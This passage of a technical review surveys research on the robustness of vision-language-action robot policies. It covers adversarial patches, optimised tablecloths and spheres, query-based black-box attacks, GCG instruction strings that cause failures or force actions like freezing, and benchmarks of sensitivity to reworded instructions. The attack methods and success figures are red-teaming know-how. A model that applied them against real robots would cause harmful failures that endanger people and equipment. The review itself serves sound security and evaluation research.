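DURA's black-box version also uses the victim policy's responses to queries. It adds noise to a harmless image, then removes the noise in small steps with an image-generating diffusion model, which keeps the result looking like a picture. At each step it tries variations, checks which of them bring the policy's actions closer to a chosen target, and shifts the image in that direction. The default setting takes 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 per patch. An outsider could hardly query a factory robot that many times, but a customer who had bought the same product might be able to.

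### How much of the damage comes from the pattern

Yang and colleagues summarise the effect of their sphere as a reduction in success of 31.2% to 39.9%. These are percentage points, averaged over 13 simulated tasks, and they hide a large difference between conditions. With a clear table, π0's success rate averaged 77% without the sphere and 37% with it. In a harder setting, with random lighting, changed materials and irrelevant objects, it went from 36% to 2%. The losses are similar in points, 40 and 34, but π0 lost about half of its successes in the easy setting and 95% of them in the hard one. RDT shows the same pattern, with relative losses of 54% and 94%. (These averages come from the per-task results, which do not quite match the paper's own row of averages.)

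The experiments did not include a plain ball on the table for comparison. This is a serious gap because the hard setting alone had already halved π0's success rate, and a ball is one more irrelevant object. Some of the loss must come from having any ball there, but the data do not show how much.

The tablecloth study has the best controls. π0 succeeded in 90% of rollouts without a cloth, 76% with a plain cloth, 56% with random patterns of the same contrast and similar smoothness, and 13% with the optimised pattern. The corresponding rates for π0.5 were 94%, 93%, 86% and 49%. The optimised structure therefore accounted for only 43 of the 77 percentage points that π0 lost, but 37 of the 45 that π0.5 lost.

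Liu and colleagues optimised the cloth's pattern on frames from just four LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Their objective changes the features that OpenVLA-OFT computes just before producing its actions, relative to those for a plain cloth. During optimisation they kept rotating, mirroring and shifting the pattern, because a robot sees different parts of a cloth as its arm moves and objects cover others. Without this step, the pattern lowered π0.5's performance by only 12 points relative to the plain cloth, compared with 44 when they included it. When they repeated the optimisation with four other random starts, the drop on π0.5 ranged from 32 to 46 points.

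The size of the cloth seems to matter more than the objective used to optimise its pattern. When Liu and colleagues optimised the same cloth with EDPA's objective, π0 succeeded in 14% of rollouts and π0.5 in 57%, close to the results with their own objective. With EDPA's small patches, the two policies had succeeded in 49% and 68% of rollouts. The cloth typically filled 12% to 24% of the main camera's image and 23% to 41% of the wrist camera's, compared with about 5% for a patch.

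DURA's control, an ordinary picture of the same kind as the attack, raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5% and π0-FAST's from 14.5% to 20.8%. The patches made from queries alone raised the rates to 86% and 100%, so here the optimised content accounts for most of the increase. Han and colleagues also list results for "physical" patches, including a 79% failure rate in the black-box case. These results also come from simulation, and "physical" refers to the real-robot recordings used to make the patches.

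### Transfer to a different kind of model

OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 all use a SigLIP image encoder, which may be why a pattern made for one of them works on the others. Liu and colleagues therefore tried the patterned tablecloth on X-VLA, which uses a different vision backbone, Florence-2. Over 2,000 LIBERO rollouts, its success rate fell only from 97.7% with a plain cloth to 91.4%. A pattern optimised on X-VLA itself lowered the success rate to 20.8%, so the smaller drop reflects poor transfer of the borrowed pattern rather than general robustness to tablecloths.

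Results from a second simulator complicate this explanation. There, X-VLA controlled a two-armed robot. Its success rate on a task with a bottle was 85% without any cloth, 53% with a plain cloth and 14% with the same borrowed cloth. On a task with a hammer, the rates were 75%, 57% and 2%. A policy that is already close to failure may fail even when the pattern is poorly matched to it. Transfer therefore depends on how well the victim copes with the scene as well as on how much its encoder resembles the attacker's.

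### Cameras, real rooms and recovery

More cameras help if some of them do not see the attack. Liu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-Object by replacing the optimised cloth with a plain one in selected camera images. π0.5 succeeded in 98% of rollouts with the plain cloth in both views, 88% with the optimised cloth in only the main view, and 75% with it in only the wrist view. With the optimised cloth in both views, success fell to 34%. This 64-point drop is nearly twice the sum of the two single-view drops.

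The results with the sphere suggest the same thing. In the easy setting, it lowered π0's performance by 40 points when it was visible in all three cameras and by 19 when it was visible in only one. It did more damage to performance when it appeared in the wrist cameras than in the overhead one. A larger sphere was less effective because parts of it kept moving out of view.

Evidence from real robots is more limited than the simulated results suggest. The clearest data come from Wang and colleagues, who stood an 18 cm square print facing the camera in the workspace of an arm running OpenVLA. With the print present, successes fell from 36 to 6 out of 50 trials on one task and from 29 to 4 on the other. Chance cannot explain drops that large, but without a test of an unoptimised print, it is unclear how much of the effect came from having a large new object in view.

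For the sphere, Yang and colleagues report that success on the real robot fell from 43% to 18% with RDT and from 60% to 28% with π0, averaged over five tasks. In all ten combinations of policy and task, the drop on the real robot was between 79% and 84% of the drop in simulation. These ratios are surprisingly uniform, since with 100 independent trials per condition, chance alone would typically move each one by more than ten percentage points. The figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

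A robot that keeps receiving new images can also recover, and this matters most when the attacker knows little about the rest of the task. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who watches the first frames of a rollout and then uses a single fixed patch for the remainder. The attacker places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest, then optimises it to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the hand's path as sharply as possible. With 30 frames, the patches caused an average failure rate of 81% on OpenVLA and 84% on Hume, another VLA. With ten frames, the rates were 59% and 60%.

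UADA, UPA and TMA, limited to the same 30 frames, caused failure rates of only 55% to 59% on OpenVLA. Under UPA, the arm typically strayed briefly, then returned to its task. Recovery was also easier in LIBERO-Spatial, where the movements are short and tightly constrained. These rates may not be comparable with those in other studies, because the study may have counted only rollouts that succeed without a patch. With ten frames, UADA caused a failure rate of just 12% on LIBERO-Long, although OpenVLA normally fails almost half of those tasks.

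Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so the attacker would probably have to use it in a later repetition of the task, unless the robot waits.

### Attacks through the instruction

Researchers have developed automatic searches for text strings that make a language model misbehave. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to find the token whose replacement would change the output most, replaces it, and repeats. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) applied GCG to VLAs. According to *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Jones and colleagues also found that strings optimised on one model can work on others.

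Yan and colleagues tested VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks that change the instruction, the image or both, on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. Plain GCG made the model fail in 79% of cases on average. Four restricted versions of GCG each made only one kind of edit and kept the instruction grammatical. Vaguer references to objects caused failure in 74% of cases, altered colours, sizes or materials in 56%, negations and changed comparisons in 52%, and looser spatial words in 40%.

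Some of these failures are not the robot's errors. If someone changes "red" to "blue" in the instruction, a robot that no longer picks up the red object may have understood the new instruction correctly. A vaguer reference can remove the only information that distinguishes two bowls. The 50% failure rate for looser spatial words on LIBERO-Long is also close to the 48% that the EDPA study measured for OpenVLA with no attack. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how a policy handles a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning.

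VLA-Fool's combined attack uses EDPA's alignment formula but changes the words as well as the picture. Yan and colleagues summarise their results as failure rates above 60% in all categories and up to 100% on long tasks, but three of the four restricted text attacks averaged below 60%.

An attacker who can edit the instruction could usually ask for a different task. An optimised string helps the attacker mainly when it produces movements that no ordinary request would, or gets past a person or program that checks requests.

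| Obstacle on the way to a robot | What carries over from image and language models | What weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen architecture | Patterns transfer between policies with related image encoders | X-VLA, with a different encoder, lost only 6 points in LIBERO |
| Camera angle | Varying the pattern's position during optimisation makes it work from changing views | The effect shrinks when some cameras do not see the pattern |
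| Lighting | Printed patterns can cause failures in a real room | Probably some of the effect, but none of these studies varied lighting alone on a real robot |
| Feedback during the task | A pattern that stays in view affects every new image | The robot can correct small deviations, especially in short tasks |
| Access to the instruction | Token searches such as GCG also work on VLAs | The attacker needs a way to insert the text |

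### Causing failure and choosing an action

EDPA, the sphere, the tablecloth and the partial-view patch are all designed to cause any kind of failure, as UADA is. In one rollout with the optimised cloth, π0.5 put milk in the basket instead of ketchup. The cloth was optimised only to change the model's features as much as possible, so nobody had chosen the milk, even though the result looks like a hijacked robot.

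DURA targets a single action, such as standing still or moving forward. Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA took the target action in 25% of steps without a patch, 67% with a patch made from queries, and 82% with one made from the model's weights. They give no figure for an ordinary patch, which might also make the arm hesitate. In a physical test, a Franka arm putting a slice of bread into a basket stopped when the printed patch came into view, continued when someone removed it, and stopped again when it returned.

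Making a robot stand still is the attacker's simplest target, since the same command works wherever the arm and the objects are. To make a robot fetch the milk, an attacker would have to cause a long series of different movements, each fitted to the current scene. Text attacks may offer more control, and Wang and colleagues describe the strings from Jones and colleagues as a way to induce targeted actions. Attackers can also change the reasoning that some policies generate before acting, as the TRAP attack does.

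## LIBERO-Para: 4,092 rewordings of ten instructions

Some of VLA-Fool's text edits changed the task, but a fair test of wording has to keep the task the same. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) builds such a test from LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene with a stove, a cabinet, a rack, a plate, a bowl, a wine bottle and some cream cheese. Only the instruction identifies the task, so a policy that chose one of the ten at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed 10% of the time.

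LIBERO-Goal also uses a single name for each object, so a policy fine-tuned on it encounters "stove" in three of the ten instructions but never "range" or "cooktop".

### Forty-three kinds of rewording

The benchmark changes the object's name, the action phrase, or both. It has three types of object change and ten types of action change, and combining them gives another thirty, for a total of 43. Most types have about 100 rewordings. Of the 4,092 rewordings, 259 change only the object's name, 870 change only the action phrase and 2,963 change both.

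| Part changed | Type | "Turn on the stove" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Added word | "Turn on the kitchen stove" |
| Object | Common synonym | "Turn on the range" |
| Object | Synonym that fits the context | "Turn on the cooking surface" |
| Action | Added adverb | "Carefully turn on the stove" |
| Action | Common synonym | "Switch on the stove" |
| Action | Synonym that fits the context | "Activate the stove" |
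| Action | Two steps | "Go to the stove, then turn it on" |
| Action | Subordinate clause | "Turn on the stove so that it heats up" |
| Action | Need | "I need the stove turned on" |
| Action | Polite request | "Could you turn on the stove?" |
| Action | Permission | "May I have the stove turned on?" |
| Action | Question | "Is the stove on yet?" |
| Action | Hint | "The stove is still off" |

The sentences with "range" and "carefully" come from the benchmark paper. The others illustrate the rules that Kim and colleagues gave to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that wrote the rewordings. The model generated object and action changes separately, merged them, and filtered the results after each stage. The rules forbade adding colours, sizes or positions, and using names that could refer to something else in the scene. The model could call the cabinet a "cupboard", but it could not use "dish",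 which could mean the plate or the bowl.

Fifteen people then compared 205 of the rewordings with their originals and judged whether both would lead to the same behaviour. A majority accepted 204 of them, and at least 12 of the 15 accepted 183. Most of the disagreement concerned indirect requests. The annotators had an easier task than the robot because they saw the original next to the rewording. Someone who saw only the scene and read "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?" might not put the cream cheese in the bowl.

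### Results for seven policies

Kim and colleagues tested seven configurations of five models and ran every sentence with five random seeds, for about 143,000 rollouts in all. VLA-Adapter attaches a small action network to a backbone of half a billion parameters. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 both combine a larger backbone with flow matching.

| Policy | Parameters | Fine-tuning data | Original wording | Reworded | Drop in points |
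|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 billion | Four suites | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | Four suites | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.5 billion | LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.5 billion | Four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Four suites | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 billion | LIBERO-Goal | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |
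| π0.5, expert only | 3.3 billion | Four suites | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |

Apart from the expert-only version of π0.5, the policies score within three points of each other on the original instructions, but their scores are spread over 30 points on the reworded ones. VLA-Adapter has the second-best score on the original instructions, and its score falls by more than half when they are reworded.

These losses are much larger than the 1.2 points that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 lost on paraphrased questions in Romanou and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, whose backbone, Qwen3-VL-4B, is from the same family and the same size, loses 22.8 points. The two sets of paraphrases differ, and a hint is harder to interpret than a cleanly rewritten exam question. Even so, a backbone's tolerance for rewording is a poor guide to how the finished robot policy will behave.

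Other groups have obtained nearly the same numbers. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.3% for π0.5 and 75.7% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, though it marks the second figure as awaiting verification. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports 46.8% for VLA-Adapter and 73.6% for its own fine-tuned π0.5. Both studies also tested policies that Kim and colleagues did not, which widened the range of success rates on the rewordings to between 4.5% for SmolVLA and 82% for UnifoLM-VLA-0. SmolVLA's rate is lower than that of a robot that chose tasks at random but performed them perfectly.

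Anyone repeating the comparison needs to check that the baseline uses the original instructions. *CoBoVLA* (2026) warns that some copies of LIBERO take their instructions from a different field of the task file, where five of the ten are already reworded.

One of the table's two controlled comparisons is between a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal alone and a version fine-tuned on four suites, with four times as many tasks. Their drops are almost identical, at 33.2 and 32.4 points. Training on more tasks therefore did not make the policy more tolerant of new wording, which is unsurprising if the extra tasks come with equally fixed instructions. The comparison does not test the effect of more varied language.

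For the other comparison, Kim and colleagues froze the backbone of π0.5 and trained only its action expert. If fine-tuning damages the backbone's knowledge of language, freezing it should help. The frozen version did worse on both the original and the reworded instructions, and rewording left it with only half of its original success rate, compared with 73% for the fully trained version. Fine-tuning may still damage the language knowledge, because an action expert that can't use the frozen backbone's features fails however good those features are. This one already failed more than a fifth of the time on the original instructions.

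### Object names matter more than verbs

Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of change by dividing the rewordings into those that keep the object's name, with or without an added word, and those that replace it. Both groups contain nearly the same mix of action phrases.

| Policy | Object name kept | Object name replaced | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | 90.4% | 39.4% | 51.0 |
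| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48.3 |
| VLA-Adapter | 66.2% | 29.1% | 37.1 |
| X-VLA | 80.2% | 46.1% | 34.1 |
| π0.5 | 88.5% | 56.0% | 32.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.4% | 63.8% | 25.6 |
| π0.5, expert only | 50.0% | 30.2% | 19.8 |

On average, replacing the name lowers success from 79% to 44%, or by 35 points. New verbs do about half as much damage. Across all object variants, the seven policies average 82.7% when the action phrase stays the same and 65% to 67% when a synonym replaces the verb. (The paper's caption gives 82.7% as the rate for the original instructions, but the seven policies average 95% on those, so the figure must include sentences with altered object names.)

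The gap also appears when only one thing in the instruction changes. Success averages about 71% when the rewording renames the object, 80% when it splits the action into two steps, and 91% when it adds an adverb.

Questions and hints are an exception, with average success of only 48%, about 34 points below sentences with an unchanged action phrase. Asking indirectly therefore lowers success about as much as renaming the object. The claim that object names are the main weakness holds for synonyms, but not for every rephrasing of the action.

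Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the tabletop setting, where few actions are possible once the policy has identified the object. The verb is also nearly redundant in these ten tasks. Six of the instructions begin with "put", so the policy has to tell them apart by the names of the objects and places. A misunderstood verb would probably do more harm in a kitchen, where someone might ask a robot to wash, fill or put away the same pan.

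The overall drop also depends on the mix of rewordings, 52% of which replace the object name. If a user always said "stove" but varied the rest of the instruction, the LIBERO-Goal version of OpenVLA-OFT would lose about 8 points rather than 33.

### Are these planning failures?

Kim and colleagues also examined the path of the robot's hand. For each policy and task, they averaged the successful paths into a reference path of 50 points. They then measured each rollout's distance from it using dynamic time warping, which can match similar paths even if the robot moves along them at different speeds. They set the threshold at the largest distance among the successful rollouts. Depending on the policy, between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures exceeded this threshold.

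Kim and colleagues call these failures "planning-level" and say the paths diverge early because the policy has misidentified the task. Failures within the threshold are "execution-level", meaning the robot attempted the right task but made a small motor error.

In these measurements, rewording rarely causes a near miss. The threshold is loose, because even the most unusual successful path counts as normal. A stricter threshold, which only 90% of successful rollouts would meet, reduces near misses from 2.4% to 0.3% of π0.5's rollouts.

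The distance alone can't establish that a failure was in planning, because it compares each path only with the reference for the right task, not with those for the other nine. A robot that puts the bowl in the wrong place, one that freezes above the table and one that wanders aimlessly can all exceed the threshold, but only the first may have chosen another task. The distance also covers the whole path, so it can't show when the robot went off course. If the hand goes straight to the wine bottle, fails to grasp it and then gropes around, the rollout may still count as a planning failure.

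The expert-only version of π0.5 suggests that this happens. It fails 21.4% of the time on the original instructions, which contain no unfamiliar words, but only 12.5% of its rollouts on the reworded instructions are classed as execution-level failures. If the original failures are mostly motor errors and also occur with the new wording, many of them must have been counted as "planning" failures. Kim and colleagues classify failures only for the reworded instructions, so this can't be checked directly.

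Yin and Zhang tested more directly which task a policy was attempting. They recorded the chunk of actions it produced for a paraphrase and for each of the ten original instructions, using the same image. For π0.5, the actions under the paraphrase were closest to those for the right task in 94% of cases, compared with 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA. Chance would give 10%. All three figures are well above the policies' success rates on the reworded instructions, which suggests that a policy often produces roughly the right motion but still fails the task.

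This evidence is also limited because Yin and Zhang compared single chunks rather than whole rollouts, and the closest of ten options may still be a poor match. About a third of VLA-Adapter's chunks resembled another task more closely, so some of its failures may well come from choosing the wrong task.

The simulator could settle much of this by checking, after every failed rollout, whether the robot had achieved one of the other nine goals. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a related method in one experiment, matching a rollout to its nearest neighbour to identify the task the robot carried out. Without such a test on LIBERO-Para, it is safer to say that the robot strayed far from the right path.

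### The PRIDE score

An ordinary success rate gives "carefully turn on the stove" the same weight as an obscure hint. Kim and colleagues therefore propose PRIDE, a metric that combines two similarity measures and gives more credit for success on sentences that differ more from the original.

Keyword similarity compares the content words, leaving out words such as "the". Let *o*₁ to *o*ₙ be the content words of the original and *p*ⱼ those of the paraphrase. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each word into a vector *e*, and each original word is paired with the most similar word in the paraphrase:

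$$S_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos\big(e(o_i), e(p_j)\big).$$

Structural similarity compares the grammar. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which, with parts of speech in place of the words themselves. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original's tree *T*_O into the paraphrase's tree *T*_P. With |*T*| for the number of nodes in a tree,

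$$S_T = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TED}(T_O, T_P)}{|T_O| + |T_P|}.$$

The paraphrase distance (PD) is one minus a weighted average of the two similarities, with *α* normally set to 0.5:

$$\mathrm{PD} = 1 - \big(\alpha S_K + (1-\alpha) S_T\big).$$

Suppose two trees of six nodes each are two edits apart. Their structural similarity is 1 − 2/12 ≈ 0.83. If the keyword similarity is 0.80, the distance is 1 − (0.40 + 0.417) ≈ 0.18.

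A rollout scores PD if it succeeds and zero if it fails. The reported total, which Yin and Zhang write out, is the policy's share of all the points available. With *y*ᵢ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

$$\mathrm{PRIDE} = 100\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{PD}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_i}.$$

In the cream cheese task, the rewording "Carefully put the cream cheese in the bowl" has a distance of 0.03, and the question about the spread and the container has a distance of 0.56. A policy that succeeds on only one of these two sentences has a success rate of 50%, but its PRIDE is 100 × 0.03/0.59, or about 5, if it succeeds on the easy one and about 95 if it succeeds on the hard one.

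A PRIDE score below the success rate therefore means that a policy succeeds mostly on the easier rewordings. VLA-Adapter has a success rate of 46.3% and a PRIDE score of 36.1. The gap is smaller for π0.5, which has a success rate of 71.4% and a PRIDE score of 65.4. The seven policies rank in the same order on both measures.

Because of the weighting, a policy that ignored a plain instruction whenever someone added "carefully" would lose hardly any points, although that failure should worry a user more than a missed hint. The score also treats all failures alike, whether the robot stands still or knocks over the bottle.

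The distance doesn't always match the difficulty, either. Splitting the action into two steps produces an average distance of 0.21, while replacing only the object name produces 0.11 or 0.12 but causes more failures. With equal weights, PRIDE therefore gives too little credit for handling a new object name. Some distances also look like parsing errors. "Turn on the range" has a structural distance of 0.38 from "turn on the stove", though only one noun differs. Across the types of rewording, success still tends to fall as distance increases, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88 depending on the policy.

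### Ten tasks in a simulator

The 4,092 sentences all describe the same ten tasks in one simulated scene, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,092 unrelated tests would. A policy that handles the wine bottle poorly will fail on hundreds of sentences that involve it.

There is little evidence from real robots. In a pilot with six tasks, Yin and Zhang's modified VLA-Adapter succeeded 50% of the time with the original instructions and 40% with a paraphrase. The unmodified version never succeeded with either, so the pilot could not show how rewording affects it.

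A language model wrote the rewordings, and people may phrase requests differently. The model also did not always follow its rules. For example, it was supposed to write hints as statements, but one hint is "Is the range hot yet?" A robot that responds by leaving the stove alone has arguably understood the question. Results also vary with the choice of rewordings. Wang and colleagues found that their six policies averaged 71% on LIBERO-Para and 84% on the language test in another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus.

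The drops apply to policies fine-tuned on few demonstrations and a single wording per task. Kim and colleagues deliberately did not train any policy on paraphrases, because generated training sentences might overlap with the test. Training on more varied instructions might reduce the drops.

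## One-word changes, and rewriting the instruction before the robot moves

Most of the rewordings in LIBERO-Para change several words at once, so they can't show the effect of any one change. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) compared instructions that differ by a single edit. They then tried to recover the lost performance without retraining the policy, by having a language model reword each instruction before the robot moves.

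They used two frozen policies in simulation. One is a π0.5 fine-tuned on every LIBERO suite except LIBERO-90, so the LIBERO-90 tasks are unfamiliar to it. The other is a π0 fine-tuned on BridgeData V2, which they ran on SIMPLER's tabletop tasks. This π0 had already been trained on reworded instructions, the usual remedy for sensitivity to wording, so its results show how much sensitivity remains after that training.

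### One edit at a time

π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time on "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time on "switch on the hot plate". Other small edits also had large effects, in both directions:

| Policy | Edit | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "stove" becomes "hot plate" | 100% to 2% |
| π0.5 | "plate" becomes "dish" | −56 points |
| π0.5 | "bowl" becomes "black bowl" | −20 points |
| π0 | "purple eggplant" becomes "eggplant" | 69% to 8% |
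| π0 | "plate" becomes "dish" | −19 points |
| π0 | "plate" becomes "yellow plate" | −22 points |
| π0 | "keyboard" becomes "black keyboard" | +42 points |

Specific everyday names generally worked better than general ones. Lower-case "pepsi" beat "soda" by 39 points, but it also beat capitalised "Pepsi" by 44. The capital letter changes the tokens the backbone receives but not what the word means, so some of this sensitivity is unrelated to meaning. Colour words had no consistent effect. Adding "purple" to the eggplant's name gained 61 points on one task and lost 30 on another.

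The policy succeeded 100% of the time when told to "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove", even though the second is one of LIBERO-Goal's own training instructions. Watts and Cui don't explain this result. The test may have used a stove in a different scene, where the policy had learned to do something else.

To find such pairs, Watts and Cui had a language model propose candidates based on earlier scores, then ran each phrase 50 times on π0.5 and 72 times on π0. For π0.5, they required a gap of at least 18 points and a p-value below 0.05. On fine-tuned tasks, 44% of pairs passed, compared with 5% on the others.

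They made no correction for the number of comparisons. At the 0.05 level, about one pair in twenty would show a significant difference even if the wording had no effect, which is about 21 of the 426 pairs. The 5% on unfamiliar tasks is therefore no evidence of sensitivity to single words there. Chance cannot explain the 44%, but the language model chose the candidate edits, so 44% is not the rate for random edits. The largest swings would remain significant even under the strictest common correction, which divides 0.05 by 426. With 50 rollouts per phrase, that correction requires a gap of about 39 points, so the 20-point gap for "black bowl" would not be significant.

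### The best wording for each task

Watts and Cui also searched for the most effective instruction for each task. A vision-language model wrote 16 rephrasings, and the researchers scored them in simulation and gave the model all the scores before it wrote the next 16. After three rounds they kept the highest-scoring instruction. Picking the highest of 48 noisy scores favours phrases that scored well by chance, so they tested the winners again, partly on starting layouts that the search had not used, and the gain remained.

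With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points better on five tasks whose nouns all occur in its training language than on seven tasks with an unfamiliar noun. With the best wording for each task, the gap was 3 points.

So π0 can often perform the unfamiliar tasks, but tests with the standard wording don't show this. If a benchmark uses only one instruction per task, a language problem can look like a missing skill. But the search doesn't show that π0 generalises to a new task when someone asks for it. At 36 rollouts per phrase, the search needs more than 1,700 attempts at the task and a way to tell which ones succeeded, and a user with a new request has neither. The tasks are also only mildly unfamiliar, since nearly all of them use the same table setup and differ only in which object goes where.

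The results for π0.5 are less encouraging. Compared with the standard wording, the best wording raised its success rate from 97% to 99% on familiar tasks and from 52% to 66% on unfamiliar ones. The gap narrowed from 45 points to 33, so almost three quarters of it remained. Watts and Cui conclude that phrasing accounts for much of the apparent generalisation gap, but this conclusion fits π0 much better than π0.5.

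Deliberately convoluted instructions lowered π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on familiar tasks but made no measurable difference on unfamiliar ones. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where it learned to during training. That claim may be too strong, since the best wording still raised success on the unfamiliar tasks by 14 points.

### From scored phrases to rules

The search has to start again for every task. Watts and Cui wanted rules that would carry over to new tasks, so they set aside 12 SIMPLER tasks for testing and gathered evidence from other tasks.

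They began by scoring phrases. For each task, a model wrote seven natural rephrasings and two convoluted ones. Eight tasks could run in the simulator, where each phrase got 36 rollouts. Another 208 existed only as recordings, so the score there was how closely the policy's gripper command matched the recorded one. This substitute tracks success only moderately, with a correlation of 0.54. The collection came to 5,453 scored phrases. (The paper attributes them to 228 tasks, although 8 and 208 make 216. The missing 12 equal the number of test tasks, but Watts and Cui say that no test task entered the evidence, so the larger figure is probably a slip.)

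Claude, a language model from Anthropic, then read the evidence and condensed it into 10 to 20 rules. Under these rules, for example, the rewriter keeps "plate", never writes "dish", and replaces "onto" with "on". Watts and Cui repeated this step three times for each type of evidence and averaged the results. Rules drawn from tasks outside the policy's fine-tuning worked best.

In use, one model takes the instruction and the camera image and writes notes on the request. A second model takes the instruction, the notes and the rules and writes a new instruction, which the policy follows for the whole rollout. This takes about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the second model, and doesn't add to the time per action.

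A model wrote 72 convoluted and 186 natural test instructions. The researchers' acquaintances, aged 11 to 85, wrote another 363. They watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult or a robot to do it.

Watts and Cui report gains of 16% to 27%, but these are relative to low success rates. A gain of 26% on a rate of 24.5% is about 6 points. With Claude as the rewriter, the percentages convert to these success rates:

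| Instructions | Unchanged | Rewritten without rules | Rewritten with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted | 24.5% | 24.4% | 30.9% |
| Written by people | 23.0% | 25.2% | 28.0% |
| Natural, written by a model | 26.0% | 29.9% | 31.3% |

The middle column is a control in which the same model rewrote the instruction using a single generic rule. The distilled rules account for all of the gain on convoluted instructions and a little over half of the gain on human-written ones. On the model's natural instructions, most of the gain came from rewriting itself, and the 1.4 points that the distilled rules added could be due to chance.

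The robot still fails on more than two thirds of its attempts, and the standard instructions have a higher success rate (36.1%) than any of the rewritten ones. Watts and Cui's significance tests also count each phrasing as a separate case, so the small p-values are stronger evidence about new phrasings of these 12 tasks than about other tasks.

### Choosing an instruction at every step

CoVer, from *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), also leaves the policy's weights unchanged but does far more computation during the task. At every step it considers eight rephrasings of the instruction with five possible actions for each, and a separate network, the verifier, picks the best of the 40 pairs. The verifier has learned to represent matching images, instructions and actions similarly. It gets better at retrieving the right action when it is trained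 on more generated instructions, when it is enlarged from 250 million to a billion parameters, and when up to eight verifiers are averaged.

Action retrieval and task completion are different measures. In Watts and Cui's test, CoVer had a lower task success rate than leaving the instruction unchanged: 21.6% against 24.5% on convoluted instructions, 22.8% against 26.0% on natural ones and 26.4% against 36.1% on standard ones. In CoVer's own experiments, a task counts as complete if it succeeds at any moment, whereas Watts and Cui check the final state. They found that using CoVer's criterion changed none of their conclusions.

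They also tested the rule method on π0.5, using 20 LIBERO tasks chosen in advance and ten natural rephrasings of each. On the ten familiar tasks, success rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, which removed about two thirds of the failures. On the ten unfamiliar tasks, success did not change.

A few words may explain nearly all of this gain. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" gained 45 points on each of about nine phrases. If all nine are among the 100 phrases for familiar tasks, they alone would raise the average by about 4 points, out of a total gain of 4.2. The rules work here as a short list of known bad words, so they help as long as users choose words that the evidence already covers.

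### Trained on a single sentence

None of this explains why a backbone that copes with rewording becomes a policy that doesn't. The simplest explanation is that the policy is fine-tuned on one sentence per task. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenVLA in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. On LIBERO-Spatial, its success rate fell from 85.6% with the training instruction to 47.6% with one paraphrase, a loss of 38 points. One of the researchers judged that about a third of all the paraphrases they tested changed the task, but excluding them only reduced the loss to 35.7 points.

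They first tried asking several times and going with the majority, a remedy that works for language models. The policy received several phrasings of the instruction at each step, and the robot carried out the action closest to all the others. With three paraphrases, success was 53.2%, barely better than with one. Adding the training instruction as a fourth phrasing raised success to 68.8%, still far below the rate with that instruction alone.

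The reason is easiest to see for an average of *K* actions. Let *a*\* be a correct action, *b*ₖ the systematic error that phrasing *k* causes, and *ε*ₖ random error. The expected squared error of the average action *Ā* is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar A - a^*\rVert^2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon_k\rVert^2.$$

Using more phrasings shrinks the second term, but it shrinks the first only if the systematic errors point in different directions and cancel. The experiment suggests that OpenVLA's errors mostly don't cancel, because every paraphrase differs from the one sentence the policy was trained on for that task.

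Training on more phrasings of the instructions solved the problem. Li, Tan and colleagues briefly trained OpenVLA further on the same demonstrations with 210 rephrased instructions. Afterwards it succeeded 83.6% of the time on paraphrases, including a set it had never seen, and 81.6% on the original wording. A control that got the same extra training with only the original instructions still lost 32 points when the instruction was paraphrased. The policy trained on paraphrases still used language, since it completed the original task only 2.8% of the time when given another task's instruction.

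This seems to conflict with Watts and Cui, whose π0 had also been trained on rewordings and still had swings of up to 61 points. Part of the difference is that Watts and Cui searched for the most damaging words, so their result is a worst case rather than an average. Li, Tan and colleagues' paraphrases also keep every object's name, which LIBERO-Para found to be the most sensitive part of the sentence.

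### Does the meaning survive inside the model?

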